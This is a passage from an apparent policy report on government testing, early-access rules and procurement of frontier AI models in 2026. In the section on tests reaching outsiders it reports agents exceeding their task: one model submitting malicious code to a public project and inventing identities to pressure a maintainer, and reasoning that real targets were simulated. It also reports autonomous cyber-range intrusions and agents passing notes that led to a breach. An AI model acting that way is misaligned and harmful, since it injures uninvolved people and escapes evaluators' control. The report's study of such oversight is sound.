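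CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) used the same kind of comparison. Z.ai, a Chinese company, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at that time. Its overall abilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and its cyber abilities were similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. This put its lag at about six months overall and about four months in cyber. CAISI called the model's results on safeguards and security mixed.

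UK AISI measured the gap separately, on cyber tasks alone. It found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI's estimate for DeepSeek was longer, at eight months, but CAISI averaged over a wider range of skills. The cyber figure is the relevant one for a government planning its defences against hackers.

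### The Zero Energy test

UK AISI published its most striking result so far on 1 December 2026, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated network that a model has to break into without human help. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete an earlier range called The Last Ones, which represented a small, weakly defended company and contained a weakness planted for models to find.

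Zero Energy has stronger defences and no planted weakness. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that UK AISI took five months to build it with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Leaving out the planted weakness makes the test more realistic but a failure harder to interpret, because the designers can't be sure a way in exists until somebody finds one.

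| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The newer Astra took a little over a third as long as its predecessor and cost about two fifths as much. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, a figure that made headlines but is not typical. UK AISI also saw both Astra models form hypotheses and build their own tools, which it had not seen models do in its ranges before.

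The model's true success rate on Zero Energy is probably above 78%. If it were 78%, and the runs were independent, the chance of twelve straight successes would be 0.78¹², or about 5%. But all twelve runs used the same network, so this calculation doesn't estimate how often the model would get into a different one.

Several features of the test made it easier than a real attack. UK AISI had switched off the cyber safeguards, and no security team was watching the network or responding. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that a smaller network has fewer ways in but is easier to navigate. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than intended, though no login details. UK AISI compares this to an attacker who already has a foothold. The next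 version of the range will test the models separately with and without this extra access.

The models also had no internet access, which made the test harder. UK AISI thinks that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, a larger computing budget or different instructions, and describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". The results most clearly show how fast models are changing, since the range was supposed to stay difficult for some time and the models solved it the first time the institute used it.

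A voluntary test may leave little time before a launch. The institute had four days with GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI published the model's system card, which describes its abilities and risks, on 17 November. OpenAI told the Guardian that it launched the model with tighter safeguards for higher-risk cyber work and extra vetting for people who wanted broader access. The British test did not necessarily cause those changes, because OpenAI also had its own evidence. Its system card put the model in the company's highest category of cyber risk, a rating that UK AISI's results support.

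### When a test reaches outsiders

Zero Energy had no internet connection, and an earlier test shows why that was wise. In July 2026, UK AISI compared two cyber ranges using seven models and 122 runs. It gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and turned off the developers' cyber filters. In 10 of the runs, an agent went beyond the task and took action against real people or organisations.

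UK AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The remaining 44 runs, with five other models, produced none. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created false identities to pressure a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. UK AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

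The runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages and reusable accounts that later agents found and used. The figures therefore do not establish a rate of 21% for Mythos 5, even in this setting.

The agents' unsanctioned actions began on 25 July. UK AISI was not monitoring the evaluation as it ran, so it noticed them only on 28 July, when its general security monitoring picked up unusual data leaving a test system. It ended all the runs within an hour and published its report a week later. The agents had not broken out of the test environment, because the testers had left internet access open.

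Some of the causes were ordinary mistakes. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the agent think it could not solve the task without going beyond the task's limits. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because earlier models had not seemed to need the instruction. UK AISI had once judged open internet access an acceptable risk and did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved. But some agents behaved the same way even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly, so better prompts would not have been enough.

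*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) later examined the model as well as the test, recreating the evaluation in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies produced similar results. In September, UK AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks of this kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

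Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Every test is a simulation of some kind, so a developer could otherwise dismiss almost any alarming result by arguing that the model thought it was only a test.

UK AISI now requires a reason for granting internet access in its cyber tests. It is also adding monitoring that can block an action while a test is running, and checks that each task can be solved by the intended route. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that open access is no longer standard in these tests. Restricting access makes the tests less accurate, because a real attacker would have the internet, but the earlier approach put people at risk who had never agreed to take part.

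The same problem could arise in the United States, where developers also supply models with reduced safeguards. An agreement that describes a government's access to a model should also set out how the government will contain it, who must be told if something goes wrong, and how fast. UK AISI contacted the affected parties and the platform that hosted the software project, and arranged to work with METR, an independent evaluator, on an outside review. It did much of this after the event, when a less open tester could have kept quiet.

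### The halt to publication

On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in CAISI because of national security concerns. On 26 June Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to White House officials Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, and Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy. He cited reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings on frontier models, and asked them to let it publish "to the extent possible".

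Budd argued that published findings help other researchers and companies build better tests, and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had shown businesses which security weaknesses to avoid. He also accepted part of the case for secrecy, because the NSA has expertise that a civilian centre lacks and foreign governments may try to steal American models or interfere with the systems that run them. He wanted the two agencies to work together, with CAISI still able to speak publicly.

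There are other reasons to keep results secret. If a report shows that a model is good at breaking into networks, hostile states learn which model to steal. Attackers can use a description of a weak safeguard until the developer fixes it, and published test questions may end up in the next model's training data. Companies may also be less willing to hand over a model if an embarrassing report could appear in the week of its launch.

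These reasons are strongest for unreleased models and unfixed flaws. They are weaker for a finished product that millions of people can use, and weaker still for a Chinese model that anyone can download and test. They also justify withholding details more than withholding results. UK AISI published its success rates, costs and main caveats for Zero Energy two weeks after the launch, once OpenAI had itself announced that the model was in its highest risk category.

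Car testing is more open. The Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, reported that the US road safety agency crashes cars into walls, analyses the data and shares it with the public. Unlike crash results, some findings about AI models could help an attacker, so the comparison supports publishing AI test results only up to a point.

The halt was only partial at first. CAISI finished its report on GLM-5.2 on 8 July, a month after the Journal's story, and published it. Later that month a joint assessment with UK AISI found that another Chinese model, Kimi K3, trailed the leading closed American models in cyber ability. Either the order exempted foreign models, these reports were too far along to stop, or the restriction took time to come into force. By August members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped releasing its reports. After the centre was renamed CAISSI in the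 autumn, its web page still listed the GLM-5.2 assessment under news. Its November guidance covered only methods.

As a result, Americans have learned more from their own government about the weaknesses of Chinese models than about those of American ones. In November and December 2024, the British and American institutes did publish joint pre-release evaluations of two American models, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. But two years later, an American business that wanted government figures on how well GPT-6.2 Astra could break into a network had to get them from Britain.

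### Who directs the testers

A tester's independence matters more when its work is secret, because outsiders can't check it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited two White House officials, Kratsios and Cairncross, to co-manage the centre, according to the report that Reuters cited in October. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

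Critics fear that the White House will alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Supporters of the change expect closer ties to the president to bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. It receives only $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, although most of the leading developers are American. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more funding and support.

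A national cyber director has good reason to want early warning of a model that can break into well-defended networks, and testing will not protect anyone if no senior official reads the results. But the officials who would receive the results also belong to an administration that promotes the American AI industry, favours some companies in it and quarrels with others. A finding that a favoured company's model is dangerous would be inconvenient for them, and a finding that an unpopular company's model is safe might be too.

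The pressure need not favour industry. Collin Burns lost the director's post after four days. White House officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic, with which the administration was in dispute, according to a Washington Post report cited by Tom's Hardware. It is reasonable to worry about a tester's links to a company whose products he will judge, and governments need rules for this because most people with the right skills have worked in the industry. But Burns had already given up his Anthropic equity to take the job. If that isn't enough, a centre that pays government salaries will find it hard to recruit anyone who has worked on a frontier model.

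None of this proves that anyone has changed a result. The evaluations published before the summer, including the one that found DeepSeek's model good value, look like honest measurement. Since then the centre has published too little for outsiders to tell whether this is still true. Secrecy is also a disadvantage for a company whose model does well, because its customers have no particular reason to believe the result.

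A law could help by giving the centre a fixed mission, a director whom officials could remove only for stated reasons, and a duty to publish what it can. In May 2026 the centre still had no permanent legal standing. Some members of Congress had drafted bills to change that, but none had passed.

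## Early government access and the selection of trusted partners

Early access gives defenders time to fix their software before attackers get the same model. But somebody has to decide which models are dangerous enough to hold back, who counts as a defender, and how long everyone else should wait.

At first, Anthropic and OpenAI made these decisions alone. Executive Order 14409 gave the US government a formal role in June 2026, and the government has probably played a larger role than the order provides for.

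### Project Glasswing and Daybreak

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability. It gave a handful of partners access through a program called Project Glasswing and kept the model off general sale. OpenAI formed a similar group, Daybreak, for its own cybersecurity model. Each company picked the members of its group. The members included government agencies as well as businesses, and often major enterprise customers, according to CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

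A developer is well placed to choose trusted partners because it knows which customers can use the model competently and can monitor what they do with it. But it also has a reason to favour the customers who pay it most. A large bank, for example, is both a lucrative customer and critical infrastructure, so outsiders can't tell why the developer chose it.

The government's role in Glasswing grew over the summer. Anthropic had said it would give Mythos to 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. In June the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's newest models, then lifted them on 30 June. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that Anthropic and the administration then continued the programme, but the department kept the power to withdraw access.

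OpenAI also varies what its users can do. In September it released GPT-6 Astra to a limited group of organisations, restricted that version to defensive work, and planned to open the more advanced cyber functions in stages through Daybreak (ITmedia NEWS, *OpenAI、「GPT-6 Astra」を一部組織向けに公開*, 2026). In November it launched a version of Astra for vulnerability research (Riley, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, 2026). Splitting a model by function makes the choice of partners less consequential, because the organisations left out lose only the riskiest functions.

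### Section 3 of the order, step by step

The order's text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security departments until 1 August to set up a process with these steps:

1. The agencies write a classified benchmark that measures a model's advanced cyber capabilities.
2. They set a threshold on it. A model that passes the threshold is a covered frontier model.
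3. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.
4. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and disclosure apply to this access.
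5. The developer and the government together select the trusted partners, who get the model early in order to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure.

The 30 days end when the partners get the model, and the order does not specify how long the partners then have it before its public release. It also sets no deadline for the NSA's director to decide whether a model qualifies. A developer with a launch date needs both periods set in writing.

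It also needs to settle what officials may do with the model during the 30 days. The NSA collects intelligence from foreign networks, and a model that finds unknown flaws would help it do so. The order mentions requirements on use but doesn't specify them, so a developer that wants officials only to test the model has to negotiate that limit. The order creates no enforceable rights, so a developer can't sue under it if officials break the terms, and an organisation that fails to become a partner can't use it to challenge the decision.

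The last clause of section 3 says that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The legal forum Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully have created one anyway, because the order invokes no statute that would support it, and that the courts would quickly block the attempt. But the clause limits only section 3, and a later clause preserves agencies' powers under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers for its export controls on 12 June, ten days after the signing.

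According to the Congressional Research Service, a voluntary process can also miss the models it is meant to catch if major developers decline to take part, the criteria cover too few models, or the review is too short to find the risk.

### Gold Eagle, the vulnerability clearinghouse

A partner with a powerful model may find more flaws than it can handle, many of them in other people's software. If 150 partners scan the same popular program, its maintainers could receive 150 reports of one flaw. Section 2 of the order therefore created a clearinghouse, in which the government, AI companies and infrastructure operators divide up the scanning, confirm reported flaws, decide which to fix first, and distribute the patches.

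The White House launched the clearinghouse as Gold Eagle on 14 July, twelve days after the order's deadline. The Treasury houses it and open-source software providers take part, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Gold Eagle runs inside a platform that CISA already used to handle vulnerability reports, and helps the agency sort a growing number of reports, according to GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*.

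Gold Eagle mainly coordinates and does not order companies to fix anything. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) also reported that the administration had not said who would run it from day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. The silence on data protection is serious because a list of unfixed flaws in important software would be nearly as valuable to an attacker as the model that found them. Funding was also uncertain, since the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse for the 2027 fiscal year, according to the Congressional Research Service.

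*AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts found the government's promises overblown but said the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first. Even that would be useful, because AI has made flaws much easier to find, but people still have to test a patch and install it on working systems, and a hospital can't do this for every flaw at once.

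Participation may become less voluntary for banks. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *White House Launches GOLD EAGLE AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026), banking regulators might refer to the programme in later guidance. A bank that had stayed out would then have trouble explaining why. As of July, nobody had explained how a bank could join.

### Who chose the partners for GPT-5.6?

The government began to influence partner access before the framework existed. On 26 June, five weeks before the deadline, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners, although it had planned an open launch. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes OpenAI's announcement that it was limiting the release at the government's request, to partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". Sam Altman called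 it "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had told OpenAI it could go ahead with a broad launch.

Accounts differ on how far officials controlled the list. OpenAI wrote only that it had told the government which partners were taking part. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) says the government had vetted the partners, and quotes OpenAI as not wanting such a process to "become the long-term default". In July an unnamed source told CNBC that the government would have to explicitly approve each partner for future Glasswing and Daybreak releases. CNBC also heard that Gold Eagle would have the White House approve which companies could get new models. A White House official denied that the government approves releases and told CNBC that decisions on their timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies".

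The best evidence is OpenAI's statement, which shows that officials asked for the delay and knew who the partners were, but not that they removed anyone from the list. The report of formal approvals relies on anonymous sources, and the order gives the clearinghouse no role in choosing partners. But the administration had just forced a competitor's models off the market, so OpenAI had a strong reason to agree to a request.

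Critics therefore say the system is licensing in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) made that case on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview, and the Center for American Progress, on the political left, made it later. Their description fits the GPT-5.6 release fairly well, since officials influenced when the model came out and who could use it. It fits GPT-6 Astra less clearly, because OpenAI might have chosen a staged release for its most dangerous model without being asked.

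### The unpublished framework

The administration had finished its framework by 3 August, a White House official confirmed to CBS News (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). Officials went through it with companies the next day. A blog post by the company SmarterX put the number of companies at about 12. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, according to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*.

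The White House did not plan to publish the document, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported. It was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covered and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended the August meetings or heard about them. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) gathered these details:

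- A covered frontier model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The framework does not clearly define the last two conditions.
- Open models are outside the framework, which expressly places no restriction on them after release.
- Developers should submit a version as close to public release as possible.
- During the 30 days the model stays in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who uses it and limits on employees' access.
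- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review.

The leaked definition doesn't match the order, which sets the test as a threshold on a cyber benchmark and doesn't distinguish between open and closed models. Officials may be using the benchmark to judge national security risk, or they may have widened the definition. A developer outside the meetings can't tell which, so it doesn't know whether a model with modest hacking skills but strong biology skills would count.

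Leaving out open models is harder to defend on security grounds. A developer can withdraw a closed model or tighten its filters after release, but nobody can recall an open one, so a review could prevent harm only before publication. Nolan points out that the exclusion also covers the models that worry Washington most, those from Chinese companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. But those companies would be unlikely to volunteer for an NSA review, so in practice the exclusion matters mainly for American open models such as Meta's Llama and Nvidia's Nemotron.

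The limits on employees' access may be the most important detail. Nolan reads them as applying to the developer's own staff, who would lose some or all access to their newest model while officials examined it. A company can use a model internally for months before anyone outside sees it, and the model can do damage during that time. Nolan recounts that agents evaluating an unreleased model at OpenAI in May began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository, which led to a breach of the AI platform Hugging Face. A limit that starts a month before release would come too late for a case like that.

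The government does not appear to have named any model that the NSA's director has designated. GPT-6 Astra is a likely candidate. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that it was the first model OpenAI placed in its top category of cyber risk. OpenAI did so after expert-led tests in which the model found unknown flaws in a browser and the core of an operating system and built working attacks on them. But OpenAI's category and the NSA's threshold are separate standards, and a model could meet one without meeting the other.

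### A release calendar

Suppose a developer finishes a model on 1 February 2027 and would otherwise release it that day. Officials use their full 30 days, and the partners then have the model for 12 days, the same length of time as between the GPT-5.6 preview and its clearance.

How much waiting matters depends on how fast other models improve. METR reported in November 2026 that the length of task a leading model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured mostly on software work, doubles about every 110 days (3.6 months). Over t days, that length grows by a factor of 2^(t/110).

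| Date | What happens | Growth in task length at the frontier since 1 February |
|---|---|---|
| 18 January | The developer asks whether the model is covered | – |
| 1 February | The NSA's director says it is, and officials get a near-final version | 0% |
| 22 February | The developer and officials agree on the partners | 14% |
| 3 March | The partners get the model | 21% |
| 15 March | Everyone else gets it | 30% |

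A competitor that didn't have to wait these six weeks could release a newer model on 15 March that handles tasks 30% longer. If every developer waits equally long, none falls behind the others, but their customers use models that are six weeks older than they could be, which by METR's trend means tasks about 23% shorter. That loss stays the same from one release to the next unless the waits get longer. ITPro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public* described leaks according to which an earlier draft of the order would have asked for models 90 days before their public launch. Task length grows by 76% in that time.

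Chinese developers don't wait, and recent US and British government estimates put their best open models four to eight months behind the American frontier. A six-week delay therefore uses up a sixth to a third of that lead. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, warned that restricting access could undercut the president's AI strategy, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). He wrote "This is how you lose the AI race" after the Chinese model Kimi K3 appeared in July.

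The calendar also leaves defenders little time. The partners, who are supposed to fix flaws, have the model for 12 of the 42 days. A partner that finds a serious flaw on 10 March has five days to repair it before attackers can use the same model to look for it. If the partners received the model on 1 February along with the officials, they would have all six weeks, and the public would wait no longer. But outside organisations would then have the model before the government had tested it. A compromise would be to give a few companies early access, such as those that maintain operating systems and browsers, because their patches protect everyone who uses the software.

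Press accounts often describe the 30 days as a period before public release. If they are right, and the partners get the model during those 30 days, general release could come on 3 March.

### Who sets the threshold and who applies it

Under the order, the NSA helps set the standard, and its director then decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside can catch a mistake. Officials could also move the threshold after seeing a model's score, to hold back a company they dislike or spare one they favour.

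There are good reasons to give the work to the NSA. It knows how real attackers operate, and involving more examiners would make it harder to keep the test questions secret. The director has to consult other officials, but most of them would need the NSA's help to understand the results.

The Federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint independent assessors from its federally funded research centres, among them MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centres have secure buildings and staff with security clearances. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from developers. They would check the evaluation, and government agencies would still make the final decision, much as they do when they authorise cloud services. The Federation accepts that another layer of review takes time and money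 but considers this manageable because the centres already have contracts and facilities.

The proposal would protect the process better from error than from political influence. The assessors would be independent of the AI companies, but their main customer would be the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. A civilian overseer would be further removed from the department. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill, would create one. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the bill, told Fortune that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned".

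The threshold can be a fixed level of ability or one that moves with the state of the art. At METR's rate, the length of tasks that models can complete grows about tenfold in a year. If cyber ability follows a similar path, a fixed threshold set at the frontier in August 2026 would cover almost every serious new model by August 2027, including many weaker than open models anyone can download. A moving threshold, as in the leaked definition, keeps the number of reviews small. But next year it would let through a model that officials considered too dangerous to release this year, which makes sense only if defenders have used the year to fix the vulnerabilities such a model can find.

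### Written criteria for partners

Membership of the trusted-partner programme may be "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America", according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist*. The order states the partners' purpose but not how to choose them. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told WinBuzzer's *New Trump AI Executive Order Seeks Early Frontier Model Access* (2026) that the selection process could be used against companies in conflict with the administration. The Center for American Progress described a hypothetical in which officials secretly admit the Republican National Committee before an election but exclude the Democratic National Committee. Nobody has shown that officials have done this, but outsiders couldn't detect it under the present rules.

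The Federation wants NIST to consult the NSA and CISA, then publish criteria based on an organisation's function. Rejected applicants would then at least know why they failed. One such rule might admit organisations that maintain widely used software or run services whose failure would endanger people, provided they can install a patch within a set number of days.

Publishing the selection rules could help attackers guess who has the model, but this is a better reason to keep the list of members secret than to hide the rules. Fixed rules could also exclude an organisation that officials urgently need, in which case officials could make an exception and give their reasons in writing.

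Writing the criteria would also expose a conflict in the order. It names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the infrastructure operators that should get cybersecurity help, including access to covered models where appropriate. Few of them employ anyone who could use such a model well. Requiring technical skill would therefore exclude most of them, but dropping that requirement would give organisations with weak security access to a dangerous model. It would probably work better to admit their software suppliers and require them to send patches to small customers as quickly as to large ones.

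### The advantage over rivals

Early access can give partners a commercial advantage as well as better security. A software company with six extra weeks of the best available model could use it to write its next product, and a bank could use it to analyse markets. Restricting partners to defensive work, as OpenAI did for the first release of GPT-6 Astra, reduces this advantage. But the restriction is hard to enforce, because finding flaws in code and writing better code take many of the same skills. Logging what partners do with the model and keeping the early-access period short would both help.

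AI developers can gain an advantage too, because the companies at the August meeting know what officials expect of a new model while others have to guess. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that a coalition from the left and right wanted the framework published, and that the preview had largely left out open-source developers. Nolan found that some developers of open models fear customers will prefer closed models as "government-approved", though others noted that companies outside the framework face fewer obstacles.

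Both effects are plausible, and they oppose each other. A cautious buyer such as a hospital may care about a government review, while a start-up will probably take whichever model is cheap and available now. Publishing the unclassified parts of the framework would remove the advantage of secrecy, and the benchmark could stay classified.

### Keeping the model from leaking

Each new partner adds people who can use the model, and any of them might lose a password or sell access. Suppose each partner independently has a 1% chance of letting an outsider in during the early-access period. The chance that at least one of n partners does so is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 11% for 12 partners and 78% for 150. If better security cuts each partner's risk to 0.1%, the chance for 150 partners falls to 14%. The per-partner risks are invented, but they show why a large programme needs much stricter security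 from each member than a small one does.

The harm from a leak depends on what the partners hold. If they use the model through the developer's servers, an intruder can use it only until the developer notices and closes the account. An intruder who copies the model's parameters can keep the model permanently and remove its safeguards. Partners who only scan software don't need the parameters, so a developer can reasonably refuse to provide them.

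Government testers are a harder case because some tests need deeper access than a partner would get. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* argues that as models become more sophisticated, outside evaluators will need more access to help developers find problems such as jailbreaks. The leaked framework seems to manage the risk of deeper access by keeping the model in a secure environment and logging every user. Officials from several agencies take part in each review, so the developer should also ask how many people will be involved.

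## Buying AI for civilian agencies and defence networks

Most officials who use a frontier model are neither testers nor trusted partners. They have it because their agency bought it. In a civilian agency, a model usually reaches them in four steps:

1. The company puts its product on the General Services Administration's Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of contracts whose main terms GSA has already negotiated.
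2. The cloud service that runs the model goes through the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which checks a service's security once so that every agency can use the result.
3. The agency's own security officials accept whatever risk remains and grant an authority to operate.
4. The agency orders the model from the company, a reseller, or a cloud provider that hosts it.

The military route is similar but has stricter security grades. At each step, officials can delay a company or move it up the queue, so a government can reward a cooperative company long before paying it.

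### OneGov and its near-zero prices

Agencies have mostly bought commercial software separately, through resellers. GSA started OneGov in 2025 to bargain directly with software makers for the whole government, and AI companies responded with prices close to zero. GSA (2025) announced in August that agencies could have ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 each. Six days later, GSA (2025) announced a $1 offer from Anthropic that also covered Congress and the courts. Google then undercut both at 47 cents.

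By May 2026 agencies had placed more than 120 orders, giving about 3.4 million people access to the tools, according to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending, but behavioral dependency might lock in federal workers*. GSA says its AI agreements have saved about $1.4 billion, or roughly $400 for each employee with access. That estimate is probably too high, because few agencies would have bought a full-price licence for every employee.

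The offers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were due to end on 30 September 2026. OpenAI agreed new terms on 10 September. Anthropic extended its old offer by a month and agreed new terms on 27 October. Google kept extending its old price. GSA's *Buy SI* listed these terms in late November:

| Product | Price in late November 2026 | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Enterprise | 50% off tokens | December 2028 |
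| Claude Enterprise | 40% off tokens | January 2029 |
| Gemini for Government | $0.47 per agency | February 2027 |
| Grok for Government | $0.42 per agency | March 2027 |
| Perplexity Enterprise Pro | $0.25 per agency | March 2027 |

AI companies measure use in tokens, which are small units of text. Neither new agreement has a minimum spend, and OpenAI also waived its licence fee of $15 per user per month, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*. State and local governments can now buy on the same terms. OpenAI said about 23 million people are eligible.

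Paying by use is fairer to an agency whose staff rarely open the tool, but it makes the bill hard to predict. Wilkinson (2026), in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, reported that the analyst firm Gartner blames vendors for not explaining how they count and bill tokens. Another firm, Forrester, warned that a few heavy users can run up much of the cost. A percentage discount also leaves the company free to change the list price. GSA got some protection against this from OpenAI, including most-favoured pricing, data on use and savings, and a review after one year, according to Bot Mutiny's *GSA OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (2026). A most-favoured clause usually entitles the buyer to any lower price that a comparable customer gets, but it doesn't prevent a price rise for all customers.

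### The FedRAMP fast track

FedRAMP authorisation has long been slow and heavy on paperwork. In August 2025 GSA (2025) announced that the programme would prioritise conversational AI services. To qualify, a product had to be on the Schedule, be in demand within government, and be able to meet, within two months, the requirements of a new, more automated process called 20x. FedRAMP looked for interest from more than five of the large agencies and guarantees that government data would stay separate. Companies that qualified got extra help before and after authorisation and could apply outside the usual window.

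ChatGPT Enterprise was first on the list and was due to finish by early November. At the end of December none of the priority services had finished, and GSA expected the first three authorisations in January, according to its *AI in Action* (2025). Those were at the Low level, the least demanding of the programme's three. Anthropic reached the High level with a separate government version of Claude, which became generally available on 30 September 2026, according to its *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026). At that point Anthropic was still seeking authorisation at the middle level for its ordinary business product.

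Federal News Network's *CIO council building list of ‘top-tier’ services amid FedRAMP reforms* (2025) reported that Greg Barbaccia, then the federal chief information officer, promised attention to products in high demand. That is a sensible use of reviewers' limited time, but it favours companies rich enough to serve the government for almost nothing for a year, because a nearly free product can create demand quickly. OpenAI had started making such an offer less than three weeks before GSA announced the fast track. Nobody has shown that officials designed the two schemes to fit together.

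FedRAMP checks whether a service protects the government's data. The fast track's conditions do not cover how dangerous or reliable a model is, so a service with excellent encryption could be approved even if its model would help an intruder write malware.

### USAi and the buying rules

GSA launched USAi, its platform for trying out models, in August 2025. It was free at first and included a chatbot, a way to connect agencies' own software, and a console for tracking use. In April 2026, 15 agencies were taking part, with models from seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic, according to Nextgov/FCW's *GSA to require agencies to pay for USAi* (2026). MeriTalk reported that by June more than 25 agencies were taking part and GSA planned to add another 60 by the end of the year.

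The free period ended in September, according to FedScoop's *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says*. Agencies now pay a platform fee plus usage costs. GSA has a reasonable case for charging, since the platform otherwise depends on money from Congress. But the timing was awkward, because agencies had to start paying for neutral comparisons in the same month that the biggest cheap offers were running out, when comparisons would have helped them most.

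The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies' spending and management, set the rules for these purchases in two April 2025 memoranda. M-25-21 covers the use of AI and requires agencies to test high-impact systems before relying on them. M-25-22 covers buying and directs agencies to guard against dependence on a supplier, with contract terms on moving data and models elsewhere and on transparent pricing. It also bars companies from training commercial models on non-public government data unless the agency agrees. These rules address the right problem, but thousands of contracting officers have to apply them, and many have never bought a model.

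### The 2025 defence agreements

The Defense Department began with four agreements in the summer of 2025, one with OpenAI in June and the others with Anthropic, Google and xAI in July. Each was worth up to $200 million for "frontier AI projects", according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*.

The department used a form of contract called a prototype other transaction agreement. In July 2025 Anthropic described its two-year award this way, and the department described OpenAI's award the same way in its notice. Congress created these agreements to attract companies that avoid ordinary defence contracting, so most federal procurement rules do not apply to them. Their most valuable feature is that if a prototype succeeds, the department can give the company a production contract without a new competition, provided it originally chose the company competitively.

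The $200 million was a ceiling, and the department committed about $2 million when it signed with OpenAI.

### GenAI.mil and its users

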